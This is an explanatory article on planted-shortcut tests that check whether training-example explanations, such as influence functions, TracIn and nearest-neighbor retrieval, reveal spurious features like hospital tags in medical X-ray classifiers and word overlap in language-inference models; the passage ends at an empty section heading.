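# Planted-shortcut tests of training-example explanations

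## How a planted-shortcut test works

A classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort new inputs into categories, such as X-rays with and without signs of arthritis. It can give the right answer for a bad reason. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a trained neural network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and that a hospital will soon use. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images instead of the bone. The engineer does not know this, has not been told about the tags, and must rely mainly on tools that explain the network's predictions.

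A planted-shortcut test recreates this situation on purpose. Experimenters put an artifact, such as a tag, into the training images of one class, train a model that comes to rely on it, and then check whether a person or a program can find the artifact from the explanations. Because they planted it, they know the right answer. Some explanations consist of training examples, such as past X-rays that resemble the new one or that most influenced the prediction. Researchers often recommend these explanations for finding faults of this kind, and planted shortcuts can test whether they work for that purpose.

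### Shortcuts, and why ordinary testing misses them

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. It is also called a spurious correlation, a confounder or Clever Hans behavior, as *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only when a model actually bases its decisions on such a feature. The wider usage, which covers the feature whether or not a model relies on it, suits planted tests better because putting a tag into the data does not guarantee that the model will use it. The tag is an unsuspected shortcut for the engineer, the person or program examining the model, who has not heard about it and has no reason to test for it.

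Real datasets can contain shortcuts like the hospital tag. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. These rates differ so much that ranking the pooled images by source alone gave an AUC of 0.861, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. One network could identify the source of more than 99.9% of the images from the two institutions. Another, trained to detect pneumonia on both collections, scored 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

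Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the clue. They drew samples of 20,000 patients, half from each institution, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the two. Networks trained on samples where one institution had most of the cases did better on new images from those two institutions than networks trained on an even split, but the gain did not carry over to images from Indiana. This is close to a planted shortcut, although the experimenters controlled only the strength of a clue already in the images.

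Newer models have the same weakness. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined a model that had learned from medical images and reports together. They found signs that it treats chest drains, the tubes used to treat a collapsed lung, as evidence of the collapse. Their work also shows why real shortcuts are hard to use in tests. Another program had supplied the drain labels for images without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected contained a drain despite a "no drain" label. Testers can't reliably score an explanation for pointing to an artifact unless they know which images contain it, and planting the artifact themselves removes most of that doubt.

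A model can score well on held-out data and still rely on a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network learns to use location and ignores shape. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but drops to random guessing once location no longer predicts the answer. Shape, location and the number of white pixels would all work as rules on the original data, and no test on data from the same source can distinguish them. Machine-learning practitioners usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so test sets normally have this limitation. It also matters when an engineer chooses which predictions to have explained.

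### Explanations made of training examples

The input whose prediction needs explaining is the query. A training-example explanation of that prediction consists of examples from the training set, chosen by similarity to the query or by their estimated effect on the prediction. Behind it there is a training-point ranking: every training example gets a score for that one query, a program sorts the whole set by score, and the user sees the top few. Where scores carry a sign, the usual reading, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, is that a positive score marks an example that reinforces the model's behavior and a negative score marks one that works against it. The better-known alternative is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the query that mattered, such as pixels or words. (A hybrid, training-feature attribution, marks the parts of a retrieved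 training example that made it influential.)

If a network calls a knee arthritic because of a tag in the image, the training examples behind that prediction should be other tagged knees, and a person can see that they share a tag. But *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier report that people tend to have more confidence in a prediction when they see similar past cases than when they see a list of contributing features. That extra confidence is helpful if the model is sound, but it is a hazard for the engineer with the defective knee model.

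### How the rankings are computed

quanda's *What is Training Data Attribution?*, the documentation of a software toolkit for these methods, lists several families. Some estimate the effect of removing an example and retraining, some track how examples lowered the loss during training, some use a simpler surrogate model, and some look for examples that the model treats as similar. Four formulas cover most of what the planted-shortcut tests need. Throughout, $q$ is the query, $z$ is a training example, each with an input and a label, and the loss $L$ is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits a label.

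**Neighbor retrieval.** A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers as it processes it. The list in the last layer before the output is a common choice of representation; call it $h(x)$ for input $x$. Neighbor retrieval ranks training examples by how close their representations are to that of the query:

$$R(q,z) = -\lVert h(x_q) - h(x_z) \rVert^2$$

The minus sign puts the smallest distance at the top of the ranking. The formula depends on the model, through $h$, but not on the labels or the training history. Its ranking can therefore differ between a shortcut model and a clean one, whereas a ranking by raw pixel distance would be the same for both. Hanawa and colleagues tested whether rankings depend on the model by comparing those of a trained network with those of a randomly initialized one. Distance in the last hidden layer passed this test, but raw pixel distance did not.

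**Influence functions.** Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, start from a question about absence: how would the loss on the query change if one training example had not been there? Retraining the model once for every example would answer it, at a prohibitive cost. They estimate the answer instead by giving the example a tiny extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and working out how the best parameters would shift. The result is an influence score:

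$$I(z,q) = -\,\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, its adjustable numbers, and $\hat\theta$ for their values after training. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss on the training example changes as that parameter moves. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse $H^{-1}$ converts it into a shift of the parameters, which is scaled up in directions where the average loss curves gently relative to those where it curves sharply. Multiplying that shift by the gradient of the query loss, $\nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)$, gives the change in the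 loss on the query. The $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the product is a single number.

A negative score means that extra weight on the example would lower the loss on the query, so the example helps. Removing an example from a set of $n$ amounts to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted change in query loss is $-I(z,q)/n$. With 1,000 training examples and a score of −50, removal should raise the loss on the query by about 0.05. Some authors flip the sign. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to an example whose removal would make the model less confident, so readers need to check the convention before comparing two tests. The scores also depend on which label is used to compute the query loss. The predicted label shows which examples support the prediction, right or wrong, and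 the true label shows which examples helped the model to be correct.

Koh and Liang compared their estimates with real retraining on handwritten digits, and for a simple linear classifier the predicted and actual changes matched closely. The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of deep networks. Their Hessians are typically non-invertible, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out, and too large to compute directly. A common fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian, but Deng and colleagues report that the accuracy of the scores is sensitive to the size of that constant. They also relay the objection that training examples the model already predicts with confidence have near-zero loss and thus tiny gradients, so influence functions tend to rank them as unimportant.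 A tag that gives away the label makes the tagged examples easy to predict, so the examples that taught the model its shortcut could rank low even though the ranking is meant to expose them.

**TracIn.** Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, replace the question about absence with a bookkeeping exercise. Training proceeds in small steps, and each step uses some examples to adjust the parameters. In the ideal version, one would record how much the loss on the query fell at every step that used example $z$ and add up the drops. Over all training examples, these sums account exactly for the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. For small steps, the drop at one step is roughly the step size times the dot product of two gradients, one for the query and one for the training example. (A dot product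 multiplies matching entries and adds the results.) Replaying every step would be impractical, so the working version uses $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters at checkpoint $i$, and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage of training. An example with a positive total is a proponent, meaning it reduced the loss on the query, and one with a negative total is an opponent. Computing the total doesn't require a Hessian.

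The approximation worked well in a small test on a digit classifier, where estimated and actual changes in loss per step correlated at 0.978. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints loses some accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss has flattened out. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that people often use only the last checkpoint to reduce computation. This looks risky when the model picked up the shortcut early.

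TracIn has an advantage over removal-based scores when many training examples carry the same information. Garima and colleagues note that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to change nothing, even if the copies together shaped the prediction. A planted tag acts as a duplicate because it recurs in many images. Removing one tagged X-ray out of hundreds would leave the shortcut intact, so an accurate removal-based score for that X-ray would be close to zero.

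**Gradient cosine.** The last formula keeps the dot product but divides out the lengths of the two gradients:

$$S(z,q) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta) \rVert \; \lVert \nabla_\theta L(q,\hat\theta) \rVert}$$

The score runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on how closely the directions of the two gradients match. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, motivate it by considering a change to the trained parameters, along the training example's gradient, that is just enough to lower the loss on that example by a small amount. This changes the loss on the query by an amount proportional to the dot product of the two gradients. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives a version of this effect that treats the query and the training example symmetrically. *Input Similarity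 from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) gives some theoretical support for comparing inputs through gradients. It proves that, for common types of network with a single output, two inputs with identical output gradients must receive identical outputs. The division also helps in practice because unusual examples can have very large gradients, and a plain dot product ranks them near the top for many queries to which they have little relation.

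These formulas can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its training loss curves sharply in the first and only slightly in the second, so the inverse Hessian multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.1 and the second by 10. Let the gradient of the query loss be (1, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Influence (estimated drop in query loss per unit of added weight) |
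|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.05 |
| C | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.71 | 8.0 |

The dot product puts A first, the cosine puts B first, and the influence function puts C first. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of disagreement on real data, using a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could compute the quantities accurately. The ranking by influence function was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of one extra training step. They argue that the rankings disagree because each method estimates the effect of a different hypothetical change, and that people wrongly blame approximation error. Adebayo and colleagues found closer agreement. They computed influence on linear imitations of their networks and measured an average rank correlation of 0.76 between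 influence functions and TracIn on 150 test images. Still, when one ranking fails a planted-shortcut test, that doesn't show that the others would fail it.

### The stages of a test

The experimenters first choose an artifact and a class, and add the artifact to training examples of that class. In a typical case, they paste a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children, in a task where the model has to estimate age from the bones. Researchers planted other defects to grade detectors before they planted shortcuts. Garima and colleagues graded TracIn by giving wrong labels to 10% of a training set and counting how many of them appeared near the top of its ranking. On a standard set of small photographs, TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the ranking, while two rival methods placed less than half there. Shortcuts are harder to find than wrong labels, because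 a mislabeled image conflicts with similar images, while a tagged X-ray has the correct label and fits in with the other tagged X-rays.

The experimenters then train the model and check that it relies on the artifact. Otherwise, a failure to find the shortcut would prove nothing, since the model might have learned the bones instead. The natural method is to paste the tag onto images of other classes and see whether the predictions switch to the tagged class. Adebayo and colleagues compute their "spurious score" this way. A model that passes the check is called a shortcut model. The experimenters also prepare a clean model and use the same check to confirm that it does not rely on the artifact.

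Researchers then choose queries, produce the explanations and score them, using the clean model as a baseline. Suppose every child in the training set has a tag, the query is a tagged child, and nine of the top ten training examples also have tags. Any ranking that returns children will return tags along with them, whatever the model relies on, so this count alone doesn't show that the explanation detected the shortcut. The count has to be compared with the one expected without the shortcut, and an alarm is informative only if the clean model does not also trigger it.

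An explanation can do well on a badly chosen score without revealing the shortcut. Hanawa and colleagues proposed the identical class test as a minimal requirement for similarity-based explanations. It requires the top-ranked training example to belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. Gradient cosine met this requirement 99.6% of the time on average, distance in the last hidden layer 88.0%, the plain gradient dot product 70.1% and influence functions 37.2%. The test is a sensible way to rule out absurdities such as justifying "cat" with a picture of a dog, but it is close to useless for finding shortcuts, because the top-ranked examples for a child can all be children whether the model relies on tags or on bones.

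### What counts as finding the shortcut

A test can check whether the ranking contains the evidence, meaning that tagged examples rank closer to the top for a tagged query than the clean model would lead one to expect. A program can do this by counting, because the experimenters specify which examples are tagged.

Even when an explanation ranks examples with the shortcut highly, a user may not notice the shortcut. For example, ten X-rays of children might appear under an X-ray of a child, each with a small tag. The user has to see the tag, realize that all ten share it, and judge that it should not affect an estimate of age. Adebayo and colleagues say that this last judgment ultimately takes expertise in the subject. A barely visible artifact, such as a slight blur in the background, might largely determine the ranking without anyone noticing it.

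The result also depends on the query, which in an experiment is usually chosen by someone who knows about the tag. A user who didn't know about the shortcut might not pick a query that reveals it. Adebayo and colleagues regard this as the critical step for training-point rankings. To confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag, a person has to submit an image with a tag and then notice that the top-ranked examples have tags too. If the test supplies a well-chosen query, part of the search is already done, so success is little evidence that the engineer with the knee model would find the shortcut.

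### Four queries in two dimensions

A small invented example shows how much the test's result depends on the query. In it, a model represents each hand X-ray by two numbers. The first reflects anatomy and is positive for children and negative for adults. The second is 3 if the image has a tag and 0 if it doesn't. The training set has four images: two tagged children at (1, 3) and (0.8, 3), and two untagged adults at (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0). Neighbor retrieval returns the two nearest training points for each query.

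| Query | Position | Two nearest training points | Distances | Class of neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged child | (0.9, 3) | both tagged children | 0.1 and 0.1 | correct |
| Untagged adult | (−0.9, 0) | both untagged adults | 0.1 and 0.1 | correct |
| Untagged child | (0.9, 0) | both untagged adults | 1.7 and 1.9 | wrong |
| Tagged adult | (−0.9, 3) | both tagged children | 1.7 and 1.9 | wrong |

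The nearer adult is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 away from the untagged child. Each of the two children is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 3^2}$, or about 3.0, away, and almost all of that distance comes from the missing tag. For the tagged adult, the roles of children and adults are reversed.

The tagged child and the untagged adult get neighbors that look right. A clean model that ignored the tag would keep only the first number, and for these two queries it would return the same training images at the same distances, so the results don't distinguish the models. The untagged child and the tagged adult do distinguish them, because only the clean model would match each with its own class. A user who knew the true ages would notice the mismatch immediately. But these two queries never occur in test data drawn like the training data, where every child has a tag and no adult does. The stars and moons example has the same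 problem. An engineer could make an untagged child by erasing the tag from a tagged one, but would have little reason to try this without already suspecting the tag.

This example is an illustration, not evidence about real models, whose representations have hundreds or thousands of unnamed dimensions. The example also gives the tag a large effect by design. If the tag shifted the second number by less than about 1.7 instead of 3, the untagged child's nearest neighbor would be a child again and the warning would weaken. Distance in a representation also doesn't measure how much the model relies on a feature, because the model's last step can ignore a feature that the representation still records.

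The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real correlations are seldom perfect. If one child in fifty had no tag, an ordinary test sample would include a few untagged children, and a model that relied on the tag would tend to misclassify them. An engineer who asked for explanations of the model's errors first would find these revealing queries without already suspecting the tag. Images from another hospital would provide many more of them, but the fall in accuracy would then reveal the problem before any explanation did, as it did for the pneumonia networks in Indiana. The training examples would serve only to show what had gone wrong.

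## Tests in which the researchers knew the shortcut

Much of the evidence for training-example explanations comes from researchers who already had a particular shortcut in mind. They chose queries that contained it, ranked the training examples, and measured how often the shortcut appeared among the top-ranked examples. Several of the results are good. But the researchers already knew which queries to try and which feature to look for, while the engineer with the knee model would have to work out both alone.

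### Word overlap in language inference

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. Models can learn to answer yes whenever the hypothesis repeats the premise's words. But "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer thanked the judge", which has the same words.

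McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a dataset called HANS in 2019 to expose models' habit of judging entailment by word overlap. Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises, so overlap doesn't help predict the answer. Four models that did well on ordinary sentence pairs labeled far too many of the HANS pairs as entailed.

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a feature attribution, which highlights single words, cannot show it well. This was a main reason Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov tried influence functions in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They trained BERT, a language model from Google, on 10,000 pairs from MNLI, a large collection of ordinary sentence pairs, and it reached 84.6% accuracy on new ones. They then retrained the model to check the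 influence scores, and found that the rankings did identify pairs that mattered. Removing the 10% of training pairs that most supported a prediction lowered the model's confidence in it by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.1%.

One of Han and colleagues' HANS queries had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. None of the training pairs that most supported this prediction were about managers. In one, the premise and hypothesis were the same sentence, and another paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". The pairs that counted most strongly against the prediction also shared many words. Han and colleagues suspected that the model was relying on shared words rather than on how active and passive sentences relate.

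To measure this, they plotted every training pair by its influence on the query and by its overlap rate, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. If the model uses overlap, pairs with high overlap should appear at both extremes of influence, because a pair can push the model hard in either direction. The plot should then be U-shaped, and a fitted quadratic curve measures how pronounced the U is:

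$$\text{overlap} \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

Here $s$ is the influence score in standard deviations from the average. A clearly positive $a$ means the most influential pairs, those with scores far above or below the average, have more overlap than the rest. For a feature unrelated to the prediction, $a$ should be about zero.

Han and colleagues computed $a$ for 30 HANS queries, one from each of the dataset's subcategories, and for 50 ordinary MNLI queries. On average, $a$ was about 0.0033 for the HANS queries and 0.00065 for the MNLI queries. For a training pair five standard deviations from the average, the squared term adds about 8 percentage points of overlap with a HANS query and less than 2 with an MNLI query.

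For the HANS queries, the coefficient was practically the same whether the model's answer was "entailed" (0.00328) or "not entailed" (0.00330). The overlap rule always gives "entailed", so something else must have outweighed it in the second group. Han and colleagues conclude that the model still recognized the overlap in those cases. But the explanation method may link high-overlap queries to high-overlap training pairs regardless of what decided the answer. A clean model for comparison would have helped to tell these explanations apart, but the researchers had none.

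A follow-up experiment counts against the simplest version of that alternative, in which the ranking only mirrors the amount of overlap in the query. Han and colleagues took the HANS queries whose hypotheses were entailed and negated the hypotheses, so that "saw the professor" became "did not see the professor". Most of the shared words stayed, but the average coefficient for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, while the one for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The experiment doesn't show which feature determined the model's answer, and Han and colleagues say that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model exploited it.

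Of these, the 50 ordinary queries are the closest to what an uninformed user would try. Han and colleagues read the lower coefficient as a sign that the model relies less on overlap there, and they may well be right. But the pattern is therefore much weaker on the queries such a user would naturally submit, and the user would also have to think of computing overlap. The method is a good way to test suspected artifacts, and Han and colleagues suggest running it on a larger set of them, but someone has to identify them first.

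### Reading the neighbors of a model's mistakes

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, came closer to discovering something. They worked on the same task but retrieved neighbors using BERT's last-layer representations, after putting all the dimensions on a common scale. Their method was about 300 times faster than influence functions, even on small datasets.

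This test used shortcuts that were already in the data rather than planted ones. One model was trained on 1,666 pairs from SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs. A second was trained on an enlarged set of 8,330, which included pairs that crowdworkers had edited just enough to change the correct label. Such edits are meant to break the link between superficial clues and labels.

Rajani and colleagues first read the nearest neighbors of queries that the model got wrong, looking for a shared pattern. They then checked the pattern with LIME, a feature-attribution method that gives each word a weight by altering the query many times and fitting a simple model to the changes in the prediction.

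In one case, the premise is that a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt is jumping into the air, and the hypothesis is that his feet are not touching the ground. The premise entails the hypothesis, but the model trained on the small set labeled the pair a contradiction. Rajani and colleagues show four nearest neighbors, all of which are labeled "contradiction" and mention colors, mostly of clothing. LIME also gave the color words high weights. The model trained on the enlarged set labeled the pair correctly, and LIME no longer highlighted the colors.

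The enlarged set caused a different problem. On another query, where one man is dressed up for a night out and the other is not, the model's answer changed from the correct "neutral" to "contradiction". All four neighbors now had "not" in the hypothesis, and three were labeled "contradiction". LIME gave "not" the highest weight. Rajani and colleagues reported that the frequency of "not" was about 37% in the original training set and 60% in the enlarged one. They also found that accuracy on entailed pairs containing a negation was 10% lower after training on the enlarged set.

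They describe this as a surprise, and it is the best evidence in this group that training examples can reveal something the examiner did not expect. Researchers already knew that negation can act as a shortcut in this task, but nobody had reason to expect that edits meant to remove shortcuts would strengthen one.

Their examples also show how easily neighbors can mislead. When the model trained on the enlarged set correctly answered the query about the jumping man, its four nearest neighbors all contained "not" or "isn't" and had the label "entailment". Someone who looked only at that query might conclude that the model links negation with entailment, the opposite of the shortcut that Rajani and colleagues found. But the neighbors also resemble the query in a legitimate way, because each hypothesis denies something that its premise rules out, such as three seated people "not standing".

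The color example has a similar problem, because four neighbors with color words may not be unusual. SNLI's premises are photo captions, which often mention what people are wearing. Rajani and colleagues don't give a base rate for color words, and they illustrate each shortcut with only one query. The word weights, the frequencies and the drop in accuracy make the case for the negation shortcut much stronger than the neighbors alone could.

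The choice of queries is more realistic than in the HANS experiment, because anyone with labeled test data can collect a model's errors. But this only helps if the shortcut causes errors in that data, and a hospital tag that correlated perfectly with the label there would cause none.

### Birds on sky and dogs in bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. To check that it relied on the backgrounds, they showed it skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them. According to an appendix, it classified 97% of these as the animal paired with that background in training, so it was clearly relying on the shortcut.

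Most of the paper, including its 54-person user study, concerns feature attribution rather than training examples. Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried influence functions in the appendix. They ranked the training images for each of 50 inputs with the planted background and looked at the top 1% (86 of 8,600 images). On average, 91% of those were "spurious", with a standard error of 2.4 points.

How to interpret this number depends on the base rate, the share of all training images that would count as spurious, which Adebayo and colleagues don't state. If they used the training set described in the main text, every image had a planted background, so counting any planted background would make the base rate 100%. They probably counted only images with the same background as the query. There were 4,300 birds and 4,300 dogs, so the base rate would then be 50%, and a random ranking would put about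 43 such images in the top 86.

On that reading, 78 is far above chance, but the count has the same weakness as counting tags among X-rays of children. Every sky image shows a bird, so a ranking that returned bird images for a bird query would score just as high. The result would be stronger evidence if the queries were bare backgrounds. Adebayo and colleagues mention "background inputs" when they introduce the result, but they describe the queries only as inputs with the spurious background. A query image of a bird on bamboo would have shown whether the ranking follows the background or the animal, as the tagged adult did for tags and anatomy.

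Adebayo and colleagues call influence functions promising but caution that confirming their effectiveness would take significant further testing. They did some of that testing two years later, using X-rays.

### A standard score for shortcut detection

Other researchers have turned this kind of experiment into a reusable test. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) put a fixed mark on some of the training images of one class and trained a network on the full set. They then added the mark to test images from the other classes and used as queries those that the network assigned to the marked class. A ranking passes on a query if its top training example is one of the marked images.

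This design avoids the problem with the birds and dogs. Each query belongs to a different class from the marked training images, but the network has misclassified it as their class, as expected if it relied on the mark. That class also contains unmarked images, so an explanation can't pass just by picking images from the right class.

Yolcu and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits and small color photographs, with ten classes in each. They also ran the identical class test (the "same class" column below) and measured how well each method found deliberately wrong labels.

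| Method | Shortcut, digits | Shortcut, photographs | Same class, photographs | Wrong labels, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | 1.000 | 0.597 | 0.614 | 0.532 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.947 | 0.500 | 0.868 | 0.276 |
| DualView | 0.758 | 0.430 | 0.868 | 0.826 |
| Influence functions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.835 | 0.907 |
| Random ranking | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.500 |

Representer points and DualView replace the network's last layer with a simpler model whose output is a sum of contributions from training examples. Gradient similarity is roughly like gradient cosine. Yolcu and colleagues calculated influence functions for the last layer only, to save computing time.

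The random score of 0.030 is a lenient baseline. Marked images made up 3% of the training set and all belonged to one of the ten classes, so about 30% of that class carried the mark. A method that always found the right class and then picked an image from it at random would score about 0.30. The first three methods scored far above this on the digits. The photograph results are less impressive, and they come from only 72 queries because the mark usually didn't affect the network's predictions.

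Influence functions never ranked a marked image first, although they usually found the right class on ordinary photographs. They were also the best method in the table for finding wrong labels, which Yolcu and colleagues attribute to the high loss of mislabeled examples. The failure with marked images fits the objection about easy examples that Deng and colleagues relayed. The contrast suggests that success at finding wrong labels is a poor guide to success at finding shortcuts.

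The failure in the test by Yolcu and colleagues also casts doubt on the 91% result from the birds and dogs experiment. Both used influence functions but got opposite results. Their networks and approximations differed, but so did their criteria for success. Every bird had a sky behind it, so any bird that ranked highly counted as a success. In Yolcu and colleagues' test, marked images had to outrank unmarked images of the same class, which never happened.

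Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, included a version of this test in their toolkit for evaluating training-example explanations. Their shortcut-detection score looks at the whole ranking instead of the top example. The user supplies a list of the training examples that contain the shortcut and a set of queries that contain it too, and can leave out queries on which the shortcut probably had no effect. For each query, the toolkit measures how close to the top the listed examples are, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of the examples down to some point in the ranking that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that has appeared by then. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each position where a listed example appears:

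$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k \in K} \frac{c(k)}{k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of listed examples, $K$ is the set of their positions in the ranking, and $c(k)$ is the number of them in the top $k$. Suppose two of ten training examples have the shortcut. If they rank first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2 = 0.75. If they rank ninth and tenth, it is (1/9 + 2/10)/2, or about 0.16. Bareeva and colleagues chose this measure because it is informative when only a small share of the examples are on the list.

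In their demonstration, the researchers added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate pictures in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. About 100 of the 100,000 training images therefore had the box. A random ranking would score about 0.001, and a ranking that put all the pomegranates first, in random order, would score about 0.2. Only a score well above 0.2 would show that a method had detected the box and not just the fruit.

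Bareeva and colleagues compared representer points, influence functions, TracIn, a method called TRAK and a random ranking, but they present the scores only in an overview chart. They warn that the comparison puts some methods at a disadvantage. They used only the last layer for influence functions and TracIn, and a single trained model for TRAK, which works better with several.

The quanda toolkit is still under development. Its current documentation lists ready-made shortcut tests for digits, small photographs and pictures of animals, but gives no scores for any method, so the 2024 figures in the table above are more useful for comparing methods. The documentation also lists tests for text models, but none of them is for shortcuts.

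### What the testers supplied

The documentation describes the score as "assuming a known shortcut", and the same assumption applies to all of these tests except the work on misclassified sentence pairs. The tester put the artifact into the query, or picked a query that had it, and then counted how often it appeared in the results. This is a reasonable way to compare ranking methods. A method that fails under these favorable conditions, as last-layer influence functions did, is unlikely to do better for someone who knows less.

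A high score is harder to apply to the engineer's situation. Even if a method ranked all 100 boxed pomegranates first whenever the query had a yellow box, a user who didn't know about the box would probably submit a picture without one. The user might then see ten ordinary pomegranates and conclude that the model was sound. The good results show that the ranking often contains the evidence, but they don't measure how often an uninformed user would find it.

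## Tags, stripes and blur planted in medical and dog images

A test of unsuspected shortcuts must also examine the explanations of ordinary queries, because a user who doesn't know about the shortcut may submit no others. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 test, the one with the knee X-ray engineer, for this situation. They trained some models that relied on a planted artifact and others that did not, then compared their explanations for the same artifact-free images. If the explanations match, an engineer who has only the faulty model cannot tell from them that anything is wrong. The paper also reports a study in which 200 people judged the models, but the computational half comes first because it measures the explanations themselves, without relying on people's judgments.

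### Models with a known fault

The first task was to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of growth, from infancy to after puberty. The images, 12,282 for training and 200 for testing, came from a 2017 competition of the Radiological Society of North America. The second task was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, with 5,778 training images and 1,656 test images. The third was to recognize ten dog breeds in photographs.

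The artifacts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", two vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. Adebayo and colleagues count the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. They tied each artifact to one class: pre-puberty for the hands, grade 2 for the knees, and a single breed for the dogs. For example, a program pastes the tag onto every hand X-ray labeled "pre-puberty". They used a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and trained five copies for each condition from different random starting points.

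To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they computed its spurious score:

$$SC_{a,j}(f) = P\big(f(x + a) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class that the network predicts for an artifact-free image $x$, $x + a$ is the same image with artifact $a$ added, and $j$ is the class that the artifact accompanied in training. Suppose a network assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty. If 900 of these predictions switch to pre-puberty when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. The condition $f(x) \neq j$ excludes images that the network already assigned to class $j$. Without it, a network that was unaffected by the tag and correctly classified a fifth of the images as pre-pubertal would score 0.2.

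A network that scores above 0.85 for one of the artifacts counts as a shortcut model. A clean model must score below 0.1 for every combination of artifact and class, of which there are 15 for the hand images. Networks between the two thresholds fall into neither group, so the test doesn't cover moderate reliance, such as a tag that changes half of the predictions.

The score shows that the tag is enough to make the network predict pre-puberty, but not that the network needs the tag. A network could score 0.9 and still recognize most untagged pre-pubertal hands by their bones. Its explanations for those hands should then resemble a clean model's, because it would be judging them the same way.

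"Clean" here also means only that a model does not rely on the three planted shortcuts. In the conference version, Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain other shortcuts and that they cannot rule out reliance on those. This is a realistic concern for X-rays of hands. Health Imaging's *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs* describes research on 40,561 X-rays of arms and hands, in which networks trained to find abnormalities often focused on the labels that mark left or right or give the technologist's initials. If both the clean and the shortcut model used such a marker, comparing them would not reveal it.

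### Three comparisons

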